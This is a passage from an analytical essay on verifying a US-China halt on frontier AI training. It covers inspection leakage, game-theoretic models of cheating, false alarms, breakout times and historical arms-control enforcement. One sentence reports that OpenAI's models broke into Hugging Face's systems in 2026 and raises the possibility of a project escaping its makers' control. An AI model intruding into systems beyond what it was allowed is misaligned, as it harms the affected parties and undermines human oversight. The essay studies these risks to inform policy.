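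FAS disputed this, arguing that inspectors could deter cheating without being highly intrusive and that adequate safeguards for secrets were available. *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* reports that the United States was the only country at the talks that did not support the protocol. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, claimed that the previous administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's policy on biological weapons, replied that it would have embraced the text.

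Six weeks after Mahley's speech, the *New York Times* revealed some of America's secret biodefence work. According to *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001), the Pentagon had built a small plant in Nevada for producing biological agents, and said the plant had made only harmless substitutes. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, without a fuse. The Pentagon denied that secrecy about this work had anything to do with rejecting the protocol, though its spokeswoman complained that the protocol would make biodefence very hard.

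The government considered all of this work legal, but a former chief lawyer of its arms control agency disagreed. Inspectors could have started the same argument years earlier, in front of foreign governments. A state with a small team doing defensive AI research under a halt would have a similar reason to keep inspectors out, even if it believed the halt allowed the research.

AI is easier to inspect than biology in one respect. Mahley contrasted biology with the chemical industry, where a limited number of recognisable plants make the dangerous ingredients and an undeclared one is suspicious in itself. Large data centres are much more like those plants, and the world has few enough of them to list and visit. The comparison doesn't hold for clusters of 16 chips, which could be in any office building.

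### What an AI inspection could expose

An inspector with access to a data centre could come away with the model itself, whereas a visit to a missile factory doesn't give an inspector a missile. A trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes, which a hidden channel leaking one megabyte a second would carry out in 23 days. A rival government would then have a model that the halt forbids it to train.

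Algorithms are easier to steal, because an inspector who reads a training program can remember the main idea. The leak would also weaken the halt, since a better training method would let the inspector's government cheat with fewer chips.

Inspectors might learn about military work without reading any of it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) warns that monitoring could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites support national security. A plan of a site's power supply and cooling would also help anyone who wanted to sabotage or bomb it.

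Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government facing a short-notice challenge inspection may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way. No state requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so this arrangement had no real test against a government suspected of cheating.

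| Kind of access | What it helps to confirm | What it could expose | How managed access could limit this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | The size of the declared stock | Layout, weak points, chip supply | Fixed routes and covered equipment |
| Power readings | Whether chips are busy | Work schedules, breakdowns, spare capacity | Report only readings outside an agreed range |
| Network taps | How much data moves | Traffic patterns and, if tampered with, weights | Send out only hashes, which the operator can check |
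| Re-running samples | Which program ran | Weights, code, customer data | A jointly guarded room that releases only a result |
| Searching research files | Whether research is forbidden | Algorithms and plans | Software that reports only possible violations |

Protecting the information in the first three rows is mostly a matter of careful design. Research is harder to protect, because someone eventually has to read a suspicious file to decide whether the work is forbidden. *Article IX* of If Anyone Builds It's draft AI treaty would place auditors inside high-risk organisations and keep "as much sensitive information confidential as possible", which leaves open how much can stay confidential.

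Military sites are the hardest case. Coe and Vaynman note that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They defend this omission because access to the bases could have helped the United States choose targets, and because partial monitoring may still be enough for a deal. An AI halt that left out military data centres would be harder to defend, because a government could move its training runs to those sites, which would already have the chips, power and secrecy it needed.

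A neutral inspectorate could see everything and report only whether a state was complying. For this to solve the problem, both governments would have to believe that the inspectorate was impartial and that the other government had not infiltrated it. The reported CIA presence in the inspection teams in Iraq makes that difficult.

### Can better tools escape the trade-off?

Daley argues that the problems of AI verification make each other worse. He considers an agreement, weaker than a cap, under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. A government that fears exposure restricts the data it hands over. The other side becomes less certain and wants better analysis or more access. Better analysis finds more violations, but it also reveals more secrets from the same data, so the inspected government restricts access further. Domestic opponents can point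 to any remaining doubt and demand a stricter standard, which requires even more intrusive inspections.

He adds that governments have to consider future analysis. A series of harmless-looking reports might reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments if combined with satellite images and hiring records. An inspector can store the reports and analyze them later with a better AI model.

The claim that privacy-preserving tools escape this trade-off is somewhat persuasive. Such tools, including the jointly guarded data centre proposed by Harack and colleagues, reduce what inspectors learn at any given chance of detection. If they made the shared site in the earlier example as safe as the separate one, a previously impossible deal would become possible. Better verification therefore need not make agreement harder, and Daley claims only that it can.

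Better inspection technology makes a treaty easier to verify only if it helps detection more than it helps spying. Suppose new software raised the chance of detection at the shared site from 40 to 60 per cent with no extra access. If it also made the secrets worth a fifth more, the parties could cut access by a sixth to make it safe again and still have a 50 per cent chance of detecting cheating, which is just enough. If it doubled the value of the secrets, they would have to halve access, and the chance of detection would fall to 30 per cent, lower than before the software. General-purpose AI analysis could easily help spying more, whereas a device that releases only a yes or no is more likely to favour detection.

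The tools also cover only part of what a halt needs. They can protect the data from a declared cluster, but they can't make it safe to let foreigners search a military base for an undeclared one or question an engineer who knows other secrets. Daley grants that a well-designed zero-knowledge proof can limit what its own record reveals. Washington and Beijing would still have to decide how much remaining doubt to tolerate, just as negotiators with better seismometers would still have had to choose between three inspections and seven.

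Daley wants any monitoring system to pass a test he calls filterability. Designers would have to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what the inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but stresses that nobody has shown such filtering can work across a whole system against a hostile state.

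Daley also proposes that experts from both sides test the tools together, under threat models they have agreed in advance, before treaty positions harden. That would make it harder for opponents to invent a new technical doubt whenever agreement came near. His precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed and tested ideas later used to monitor the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Its work took two decades, and he thinks an AI counterpart would have to move much faster.

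## How suspicion can undo an agreement both sides want

Inspections that protect a government's secrets leave its rivals with some doubt about whether it is cheating. Two governments might both prefer a halt to a race, and both keep to it, yet still abandon it because each decides that it can't risk relying on the other. How much doubt a halt can survive depends on what each government thinks it could gain by cheating.

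### Two games

Game theorists study such choices by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes a government likes better. The table shows one government's numbers in two well-known games. In both, each government secretly decides whether to honor the halt or to race.

| Outcome | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the halt | 4 | 4 |
| It cheats on a rival that keeps the halt | 3 | 5, or 1 if the rival catches it |
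| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It keeps the halt and the rival cheats | 0 | 0 |

The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. In an AI stag hunt, both governments like mutual restraint best, so neither wants to exploit the other. Suppose each government values mutual restraint at 4, racing while its rival holds back at 3, racing when both race at 2, and holding back while its rival races at 0. If p is the chance that the rival keeps the halt, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is worth more only if p is above 2/3. A government that is 60 per cent sure of its rival will therefore race, even if the rival was honest and both would have preferred the halt.

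In the prisoner's dilemma, a government certain of its rival's honesty would still gain a point by cheating, so more trust doesn't help. Detection can remove that gain. If the rival catches cheating with probability d, the expected score from cheating is 5(1 − d) + d, or 5 − 4d. This is less than the 4 points each side gets when both comply if d is above 25 per cent.

That is enough only for a government with no doubts about its rival. A government that might itself be cheated needs both detection and trust, and restraint is its better choice only if p is above 2/(1 + 4d).

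| Chance of catching a cheat | Trust needed if the victim gets 0 either way | Trust needed if the victim gets 1 when it catches the cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 67% | 60% |
| 75% | 50% | 38% |
| 100% | 40% | 25% |

With a 50 per cent chance of detection, the average payoff from cheating is 3, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Even perfect detection doesn't remove the need for trust, because the victim may already have fallen behind by the time it discovers the cheating.

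### Which game AI resembles

Whether an AI ban is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends mostly on how a leader views the danger. For leaders who share MIRI's fears, it is at worst a stag hunt, since they would gain little from building superintelligence first. Belrose, who expects enormous gains from covert research, describes a prisoner's dilemma. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also prepares for a prisoner's dilemma in Plan A, its July 2026 scenario for a deal between the United States and China. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the deal has to benefit each country even if the other tries as hard as it can to cheat.

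Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, also models a pause as a prisoner's dilemma, and his payoffs show why governments would be tempted to cheat. Each government values survival at 1 and full control over the outcome at another 4, and expects half of that control if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. After subtracting development costs, a government gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. With these payoffs, a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. Gan concedes that there is no evidence to guide the values he puts on survival and control.

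A modest change in a leader's beliefs can change the game. If a leader put the risk from one country's project at 35 per cent instead of 20, Gan's formula would give cheating a payoff of 2.45, slightly less than restraint, and the game would become a stag hunt. Without monitoring, that leader would still have to be 92 per cent sure that the rival would hold back before doing the same. Fear may also lead governments to agree on a lower cap, which each would then be tempted to exceed slightly.

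The value of control matters just as much. If control were worth only twice as much as survival, rather than four times, cheating would be no better than restraint. A leader who expects the first superintelligence to settle the contest permanently will value control very highly, while one who expects rivals to catch up within a year won't. Daley argues in War on the Rocks that a deal is most plausible when neither side can be sure a lead would last.

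Gan's own simulation gives some reason to doubt that cheating would be decisive. A country that is six months behind and cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes its paused rival after 12 months. But the rival restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach the final milestone, AI better than human scientists in every field. In this simulation, cheating is worth a great deal only if a country can make use of a temporary lead.

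### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis used both games in his 1978 article "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma". The dilemma is that the steps a state takes to protect itself often make its neighbours less safe, even if it does not want to attack them. The neighbours respond by arming, and everyone ends up worse off. Jervis argued that the dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and when defensive preparations look the same as offensive ones.

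AI under a halt could easily meet both conditions. Believing that a lead in AI would be decisive has much the same effect as believing that whoever attacks first wins. And, as the cryptography pause suggested, a rival could hardly tell defensive research from cheating. The first condition could change because it is a belief, but the second comes from the technology.

Jervis also suggested remedies, including reducing the harm to the victim of cheating. In the stag hunt, if the victim got 1 instead of 0, a side would need to be only 50 per cent sure of the other's restraint, rather than 67 per cent, to show restraint itself.

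### From an alarm to a verdict

Governments will rarely have proof of cheating. They are more likely to have to judge whether a state is guilty from evidence such as a building with too much cooling or a power reading that doesn't fit the declared work.

Suppose analysts think there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is cheating. Their test sets off an alarm for 80 per cent of cheats, but also for 10 per cent of honest states. Out of 1,000 such cases, 50 would involve cheating, and 40 of those would set off the alarm. Another 95 alarms would come from the 950 honest cases. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30 per cent, would be caused by actual cheating.

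In the stag hunt, that is almost enough to end the halt, because trust would have fallen to 70 per cent, just above the two thirds that restraint requires. If the analysts had started with a suspicion of 6 per cent instead of 5, a difference too small for any intelligence agency to measure, the same alarm would have pushed trust down to 66 per cent and made racing the better choice.

| Suspicion beforehand | After no alarm | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
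|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 7% | 39% |
| 5% | 1% | 30% | 77% |
| 20% | 5% | 67% | 94% |
| 50% | 18% | 89% | 98% |

Two officials can therefore honestly draw opposite conclusions from the same alarm. A second alarm is much stronger evidence, but only if it comes from an independent source, such as a tip from an employee rather than another photograph of the same building. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. With one test a month, an honest state would have a 72 per cent chance of setting off at least one alarm in a year. If it set off only one, analysts should count the other 11 months in its favour, but politicians may remember only the alarm.

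Some officials start from a suspicion that evidence can hardly reduce. In May 2025 Mike Kuiken, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, said of China's AI, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain." The Washington Times (2025) reported that he wanted Americans to assume this at all times. That may be prudent for planning defences, but if officials judged compliance with a halt this way, they would treat each month without signs of cheating as evidence that the cheating was well hidden.

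The people who judge an alarm may also lack the knowledge to do it well. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both the United States and China, the bodies that know most about testing AI models have little authority, while those with authority can't test the models themselves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the government's deepest expertise in model testing, but it can't license models or control their release. In June 2026, officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations for the time being. China still has no body with clear authority to judge the risks of frontier AI.

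Accidents make the problem harder. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, warns that each government could mistake the other's technical failure for a hostile act, with little time or information to tell the difference. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry during a halt, Beijing would have had to decide whether it was seeing an accident, an attack or a secret project that had escaped its makers' control.

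### Iraq in 2003

Before 1991, inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme. In 2003 the United States and its allies made the opposite mistake and went to war over weapons Iraq no longer had.

In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed chemical and biological weapons it had hidden from UN inspectors, without witnesses and with few records. When inspectors returned in November 2002, after an absence of almost four years, Iraq handed over a declaration of about 12,000 pages but could not account for everything it had once made. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, told the Security Council in January 2003 that Iraq claimed to have destroyed some 8,500 litres of anthrax in 1991 but had given no convincing evidence of this. He did not conclude that the anthrax still existed, but neither he nor Iraq could show that it was gone.

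American intelligence agencies had judged in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Their evidence included aluminium tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for enriching uranium, but experts at the US Department of Energy thought they were for rockets. In less than four months, Blix's inspectors carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and found no stockpiles. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The invasion began 13 days later. American-led investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

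A presidential commission found in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Analysts had often treated the lack of evidence as proof that Iraq was hiding the weapons well. Iraq had earned much of this suspicion, because it had lied for years and kept obstructing inspectors after it had disarmed. Saddam Hussein also wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. Robert Jervis, who later studied the failure, thought that the analysts' conclusion had been plausible and that better analysis would have made them less certain but would not have led them to the truth.

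American leaders had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam, so more cautious intelligence might not have prevented the war. But the case still shows how hard it is for a government to prove that it no longer has something.

Under an AI halt, honest governments could face the same difficulty with chips. If a country had a million declared chips and a tenth failed each year, it would have to account for 100,000 a year. If its technicians threw them away without witnesses, a rival could reasonably wonder whether they were running somewhere else. Inspectors can prevent that suspicion by recording the chips' serial numbers and watching them being destroyed. Compliance with a ban on keeping certain models would be much harder to prove, because a government can delete a file in front of inspectors but can't show that no other copy exists.

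### Reserve projects

A government that wants the halt to last may still prepare for it to fail. In his research on nuclear weapons, Vipin Narang distinguishes three strategies, which Allison and Herzog (2025) apply to new technology in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. A state that hedges builds up its abilities under cover of a lawful civilian programme and puts off deciding whether to make a bomb. A state that hides pursues the bomb in secret, and a state that sprints races for it openly.

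Hedging would be easy under an AI halt. A government could keep a team of good researchers together on permitted work, hold spare chips in a declared warehouse and store detailed plans for the next training run. These steps might all be legal, and each would let the government resume development sooner.

The reserve would look like the early stages of cheating to a rival that discovered it. If each such discovery is twice as likely in a country that is cheating as in an honest one, four of them would raise the rival's suspicion from 5 per cent to 10, 17, 30 and then 46 per cent. In the stag hunt, restraint is no longer the better choice once suspicion passes 33 per cent, so the fourth discovery would end the halt even though nobody had broken it. The rival would probably have started its own reserve well before then, giving the first government similar grounds for suspicion.

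Reserves also have a benefit, because a government with one would lose less if its rival cheated. In the stag hunt, that could lower the trust it needs from 67 to 50 per cent. If both sides had reserves of that value, the halt would survive the four discoveries but not a fifth, which would raise suspicion to 63 per cent. Governments could declare their reserves to avoid the shock of discovery, but a rival would then learn what to copy or sabotage.

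Allison and Herzog expect a state that is hiding a nuclear programme to respond to a sudden improvement in detection by pausing, giving up or racing to finish. The same might happen with AI if a new satellite made hidden data centres easier to find. If a government's covert project was close to success, it might stop hiding the project and use its declared chips for it too.

### How long a secret project might stay hidden

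Suspicion would do less damage if governments knew they had years to investigate. Published estimates of the time available differ enormously, mainly because they start from different assumptions about the cheating government.

The longest estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which assumes that inspectors and sales records could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips and that the other country hides the remaining 1.5 per cent to train the most dangerous military AI it can. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, the hidden project would need more than a decade to reach a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability that gave it a decisive advantage. Scott Alexander, who wrote the summary, also wrote some of Plan A, so the summary is not independent.

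That decade is an estimate of breakout time, the time a cheat needs to turn a violation into a decisive advantage. Breaking a training cap would take far less time. If the world has about 50 million H100-equivalents, 1.5 per cent of them, or 750,000, could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 39 days. For most of Plan A, until the mid-2030s, the two countries keep raising a shared ceiling on AI ability, so a cheat with few chips has to overtake an advancing frontier. Under a halt, the frontier would stay fixed, and a cheat with the same hidden chips would probably catch up sooner.

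Gan gets a much shorter time because in his scenario the cheating country secretly continues its whole national programme and only has to overtake a rival that has stopped. It needs 12 months if it starts when the pause does, but only 5.7 months if it starts two years in, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months during the pause. If the two countries had equal computing power, a cheating country that was six months behind at the start would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. A halt that also stopped the production of new chips would slow the cheating country down.

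Shorter breakout times require more monitoring, and in Gan's example, after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to the two governments. Doubling the cost of monitoring makes the deal impossible from the start, while halving it delays that point to 31.8 months, still far short of a 20-year halt.

Gan's detection rate can also serve as a simple model of how long a project would stay hidden. To deter cheating at the start, inspectors need about a 3.2 per cent chance of finding a secret project each month. At that rate, they would take 31 months on average to find one. The table applies the rate to several breakout times.

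| Breakout time | Chance that inspectors find the project first |
|---|---|
| 5.7 months | 17% |
| 12 months | 32% |
| 5 years | 85% |
| 10 years | 98% |

The same inspectors would make a halt quite safe if the AI Futures Project is right that cheats would need a decade, but very unsafe if cheats needed only 12 months. A 32 per cent chance of being caught would deter a government with Gan's payoffs, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. That figure is the chance of detection needed for deterrence in his example, not an estimate of what inspectors could achieve.

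There is little actual evidence about detection rates. Joshua Clymer's tests of his satellite classifier don't show how soon anyone would photograph a hidden site or act on the picture. Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyze the response to a discovery.

AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* guesses that three to nine months typically pass between a company first having a new frontier capability and announcing it. A government hiding a treaty violation could presumably keep quiet for longer, because those companies have broken no treaty and usually want to sell the result.

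Assuming a constant monthly chance of detection is also too simple. Allison and Herzog, writing about nuclear weapons, expect concealment tools to improve steadily because companies develop them for other purposes, while detection improves in jumps, usually after a crisis. If AI follows that pattern, the chance of detection would fall gradually for years between improvements in detection. Their model gives detection a starting score of 50 and concealment 20, but they offer it as a way to organise thinking, not as a forecast.

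### Knowing how far a rival has got

In "Racing to the Precipice", a model of an AI race first published in 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman reached the counterintuitive result that competitors, such as governments, are less safe when they know more about each other's progress. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how much care to take, but care slows it down. The team with the highest skill minus care wins, and a disaster is more likely the less care the winner took.

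Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and each thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. If the leader is ahead by 0.1, on a scale where complete safety would use up a lead of 1, it can take only 0.1 of care, because with any more the other team could win by taking almost none. At that level of care, the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. With a lead of 0.6, the leader could take more care and the chance would be 40 per cent. Teams that know nobody's skill, including their own, can't tell that a race is close, and in the model they take more care on average.

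The model describes a race, so its result doesn't mean that inspections would make a halt more dangerous. Evidence that a rival's chips are switched off raises trust without showing who is ahead. Evidence about the rival's best AI model or newest algorithm is riskier because it could show that the two countries are nearly level. Each may then expect a desperate race if the halt collapses, and prepare for one.

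*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that governments agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown, such as fast growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. Acting on that sign would be risky because each government would need to learn a good deal about the other's progress. Inspectors could reveal less by reporting only that someone had crossed an agreed line, but even that would suggest who was close to the lead in AI.

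### Distrust in Washington and Beijing

Much of the American distrust in 2026 concerns theft and smuggling. Lohn (2026) testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in April that China's reasons to steal AI had been limited until recently, but that this was changing. He described many American AI companies as relative upstarts with little experience of sophisticated espionage. American officials have also accused China of breaking a 2015 agreement between Presidents Obama and Xi that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking for commercial gain.

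The House Select Committee on the CCP examined how Chinese organisations still obtain the chips, tools and models they need. It believes that the United States and its allies control the chokepoints that will decide whether China can lead in AI for long, and it complains that Washington has not made full use of them. A Chinese official who read that could reasonably suspect that an American offer of a halt was another attempt to keep China behind. An American could suspect that China wanted a halt in order to hold the United States back. Astral Codex Ten argues that China might accept Plan A partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie.

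Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, sees a contradiction in American policy. Washington wants to discuss shared dangers but treats Chinese frontier AI as a threat and responds with more sanctions and export controls. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, Americans argued over whether Chinese firms had trained their models on the output of American ones. Bessent suggested sanctions, and China's commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism". Xiao also criticises Beijing for not saying publicly what it wants from the AI dialogue.

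The United States and China already suspect each other's technology. Xiao reports that the United States has restricted Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power inverters on security grounds. China's national vulnerability database listed what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Verifying a halt would mean putting foreign devices inside data centres, which are far more sensitive than office computers.

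Wagman and Xiao both think the two governments can cooperate without trusting each other. Wagman wants to make cheating detectable and its consequences bad enough that complying is the rational choice, which would suit a prisoner's dilemma. Xiao puts more weight on avoiding misunderstandings, which suits a stag hunt, and suggests emergency contacts between agencies and regular meetings of technical experts. A halt would probably need both approaches, since neither government can be sure which game the other thinks it is playing.

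Within weeks of Xiao's article, the two governments announced their channel for AI incidents. Xiao had also advised them to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, but Washington tightened its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen meeting.

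## What happens after cheating is found

Even if inspectors find a secret data centre and everyone agrees on what it is, the halt survives only if other governments respond in a way that makes cheating not worth the risk. The American strategist Fred Iklé raised this problem in *After Detection* (1961), when governments were arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests. He pointed out that a government tempted to cheat also plans how to escape the penalty. If it expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction, even excellent inspections won't deter it.

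A year earlier, in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Ikle (1960) sorted the possible reactions into four kinds: world opinion, political moves by the injured country, military steps to restore the position it would have had without the treaty, and measures that go further. He expected little from world opinion, because the public forgets quickly, and he did not think restoring the old position would deter much. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes his summary of the cheat's view: "heads you lose, tails we're even".

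Under an AI halt, the restoring step would be to resume training. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a chance of detection above 25 per cent was enough to deter a government sure of its rival's honesty, because a government caught cheating ended up worse off than in a race. If the only penalty is the race itself, the chance has to be above 33 per cent. But no chance of detection is high enough to deter a government that likes a race as much as the halt, perhaps because it signed under pressure, so Iklé's summary is exactly right for that kind of government.

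Iklé concluded that the injured country has to be visibly ready to spend more on defence and to risk a sharper arms race. This is hard for leaders who want a halt because they think superintelligence would kill everyone. If they threatened to resume training, they would be threatening to endanger themselves, and a cheat might not believe them, so they would need some other response.

### The time available

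The response also has to come soon enough. Counting from the start of the violation, a halt is enforceable only if

detection + attribution + decision + response < breakout time.

Attribution means establishing that the activity is a violation and identifying who is responsible. The response is complete when the project stops, which may be long after a government announces sanctions.

Suppose other governments detect a project after six months, spend two months confirming what it is and one month deciding what to do, and need three more to stop it. If breakout takes 24 months, this 12-month response leaves them a year to spare. Six months to detection is optimistic, though, given that known treaty violations stayed hidden for years.

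The project could instead start later in the halt, with the same number of chips but better algorithms. If computation is the main obstacle, breakout time falls at the same rate as the computation needed. The table compares the common estimate, that the computation needed falls threefold each year, with progress at a third of that rate, which might happen if the leading researchers stopped work.

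| When the project starts | Breakout time, slowed progress | Margin | Breakout time, threefold progress | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the halt | 24 months | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| After 1 year | 17 months | 5 months | 8 months | 4 months too late |
| After 2 years | 11.5 months | Half a month too late | 2.7 months | 9 months too late |
| After 3 years | 8 months | 4 months too late | 0.9 months | 11 months too late |

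The margin disappears in under eight months at the threefold rate and in less than two years at the slower one. It would probably shrink more slowly than this, because a cheating government also needs time to turn a model into weapons or some other advantage, and better training algorithms shorten that work less than they shorten training. Even so, a procedure that works in the first year may be useless by the third.

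Governments can't do much about a violation they haven't noticed, but they can prepare the other three steps in advance. If they cut those steps from six months to two, the enforcers would finish at the same time as an eight-month breakout instead of four months after it.

### Private challenge and publicity

The mildest response is to ask the other government privately for an explanation. This can clear up a false alarm with little effort, or end a violation that the government's leaders didn't know about or can stop without embarrassment. But it also warns a government that is determined to cheat, which may then move the chips or work faster. Gorbachev responded to private pressure over biological weapons with denials.

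A public accusation puts more pressure on the cheat and can bring in allies, but it may reveal how the accuser found out, and it makes backing down humiliating. Allies may also not believe the accusation. Roberts traces some of their doubts about American evidence to the 1980s, when Washington failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Asia. He adds that doubting the evidence can be convenient for governments that don't want to act on it.

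The United States tried both methods in a dispute over a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because a radar deep inland could help run a national missile defence. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large one under construction hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border, facing across Siberia. The Soviet government claimed it was for tracking spacecraft.

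American diplomats raised the issue of the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission, a private US-Soviet body for such disputes, and President Reagan made the accusation public in January 1984. One American defence secretary, quoted by Roberts, called the commission "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept". Senator Malcolm Wallop complained that the wider debate over Soviet violations had become legal and technical quibbling, when the real issue was the state of America's own forces.

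In 1987 the Soviet government stopped construction and let a group of American congressmen visit the site. The US government then said it would not conclude a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons until the radar was gone. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to his parliament that the radar violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Workers later dismantled the radar.

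The outcome was good, but it took six years, a new Soviet leader and a second treaty that he wanted. The delay did little harm because the radar was unfinished and would have been little use without a network of interceptor missiles. Six years is three times the breakout time in the example above.

### Sanctions and the denial of chips

Sanctions can penalize a country for cheating and limit how far its project can grow. The most relevant sanction is cutting off chip supplies, which is practical against most countries because the supply chain is narrow. But the cheating country would still have the chips it already holds. If a tenth of them failed each year and it could replace none, a project that would have taken 24 months would take about 27.

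Chip denial is also a weak threat against China because the United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, and has since October 2022. To restore the threat, Washington would have to relax the controls when the halt began, which would give China more chips to hide. China can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 with export controls on rare earths, the metals that many electronic devices and weapons need.

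North Korea is the clearest case of sanctions that came too late. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992, IAEA inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared, and early the next year the agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea responded in March 1993 by giving the three months' notice that the treaty requires for withdrawal. The Security Council asked it to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

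North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and new reactors. Roberts reports that the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to bring North Korea to the deal. Roberts adds that China had ruled out sanctions and that the only alternative seemed to be a war neither China nor Russia would support. The freeze lasted until 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium.

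North Korea then expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty the next day, since it had already used up all but one day of its notice period. It tested a nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006. Five days later, more than 13 years after the IAEA's demand, the Security Council imposed its first sanctions for the nuclear programme, in Resolution 1718. North Korea tested five more bombs by 2017 and still has its arsenal. The Agreed Framework did stop it from producing new plutonium for about eight years, a better record than the sanctions have.

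### Withdrawal

A government harmed by cheating can also leave the agreement. It is then free to match what the cheater is doing, but its withdrawal also releases the cheater from the rules and ends any inspections.

The INF treaty ended after an accusation of cheating. In 2013 American officials privately raised concerns about a Russian ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, that they believed had flown farther than the treaty allowed. They made the accusation public in 2014. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violating the treaty with its missile-defence launchers in Europe. By 2017, according to Washington, Russia was deploying the missile. The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019, left the treaty on 2 August and tested its own ground-launched cruise missile 16 days later.

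In Iklé's terms this was a restorative measure, but it restored very little at first, because Russia had already deployed its missiles while the United States was only starting to test. Another country's violation can also give a government an excuse to leave a treaty it already wants to leave. The Trump administration also had reason to leave because China had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of the banned kind.

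Withdrawing from a halt would have the same effect and leave less time to catch up. It might still be the most likely response, because a country can withdraw without any other country's consent and its own AI companies would probably welcome it.

### Sabotage and attack

Sabotage is the first response that can directly disrupt a project already under way. Saboteurs might corrupt a training run, damage chips or cut the power. They can do this without admitting it, which gives the cheating government a chance to stop without losing face. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly created by the United States and Israel, which destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010.

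Sabotage usually only delays a project. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that Stuxnet probably affected 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If a saboteur destroyed 11 per cent of a cluster at the start of a 24-month project, the rest could finish in about 27 months. Developers also save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to one made before the damage. The victim may retaliate in kind, and will have improved its security, making the next attempt harder.

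A military attack can destroy the buildings and chips if the attacker knows where they are, but not what the researchers have learned, or a finished model if somebody has kept a copy. The greatest risk of an attack is war, which could become nuclear if the target has nuclear weapons.

Attacks can also end inspections. Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British forces bombed the country for obstructing them, and did not return for almost four years. In June 2025 Israel struck Iran's nuclear sites, and nine days later American aircraft hit targets including the buried enrichment plant at Fordow. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA that summer, and inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A strike on a data centre could similarly leave other governments less sure where the remaining chips were.

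### The draft agreement's plan

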